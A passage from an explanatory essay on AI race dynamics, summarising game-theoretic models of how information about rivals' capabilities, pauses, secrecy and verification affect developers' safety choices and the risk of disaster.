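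Each team in the model has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, and the chance of a disaster is one minus the winner's safety level. Suppose there are two teams, their capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, and each would find the other's victory as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%.

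If both capabilities are public, the weaker team has nothing to lose by abandoning safety altogether. The stronger team can then take only as much precaution as its lead allows. The average lead is a third, so the average risk rises to 67%. The risk is below 50% when one team is far ahead, but when the teams are nearly level, both know that almost any precaution could make them lose the race.

A visible slowdown could make this worse. If the leader's advantage fell from 0.4 to 0.2 while it paused, the risk in this example would rise from 60% to 80%. The example leaves out anything the leader might learn about safety during the pause, which is the usual reason for pausing. Armstrong and colleagues also cautioned that their results would need to be confirmed in more realistic models.

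The effect probably depends on how much a small lead is worth. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, solves for the safety choices that countries make with different information about each other's capabilities, as Gan describes it, and examines how uncertainty and the decisiveness of the race affect the risk. Learning that a rival is close is a strong reason to cut corners if a slightly better model wins everything, but a much weaker one if several companies can share the market.

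*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) points to a related danger, since a rival can react to being behind only once it knows that it is. People playing a simplified game may not behave like company or state leaders, but METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its speed could plausibly have made some competitors hurry.

Secrecy also carries risks. According to the online reference entry *AI race*, teams that believe ignorance is safer may become more secretive, which would make it harder for them to trust each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cannot agree to slow down, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take.

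Information is more useful when rivals would like to stop together. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster relative to their profits prefer to stop if and only if their rivals do. When they can't observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping the others will give up first. Quick, reliable evidence that one firm has stopped could let the others stop too.

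A verifier could reduce the conflict between these results by reporting what a developer is doing but not how capable its models are. An evaluator at Anthropic could confirm that the pretraining run had not started and leave out the scores of unreleased models. METR's assessment did nearly the opposite, because it was meant to measure progress. This approach would not hide everything, since rivals can test a company's public models and estimate how much of its lead it will lose through a confirmed delay. They would learn more about a developer with a small lead than about one that was far ahead.
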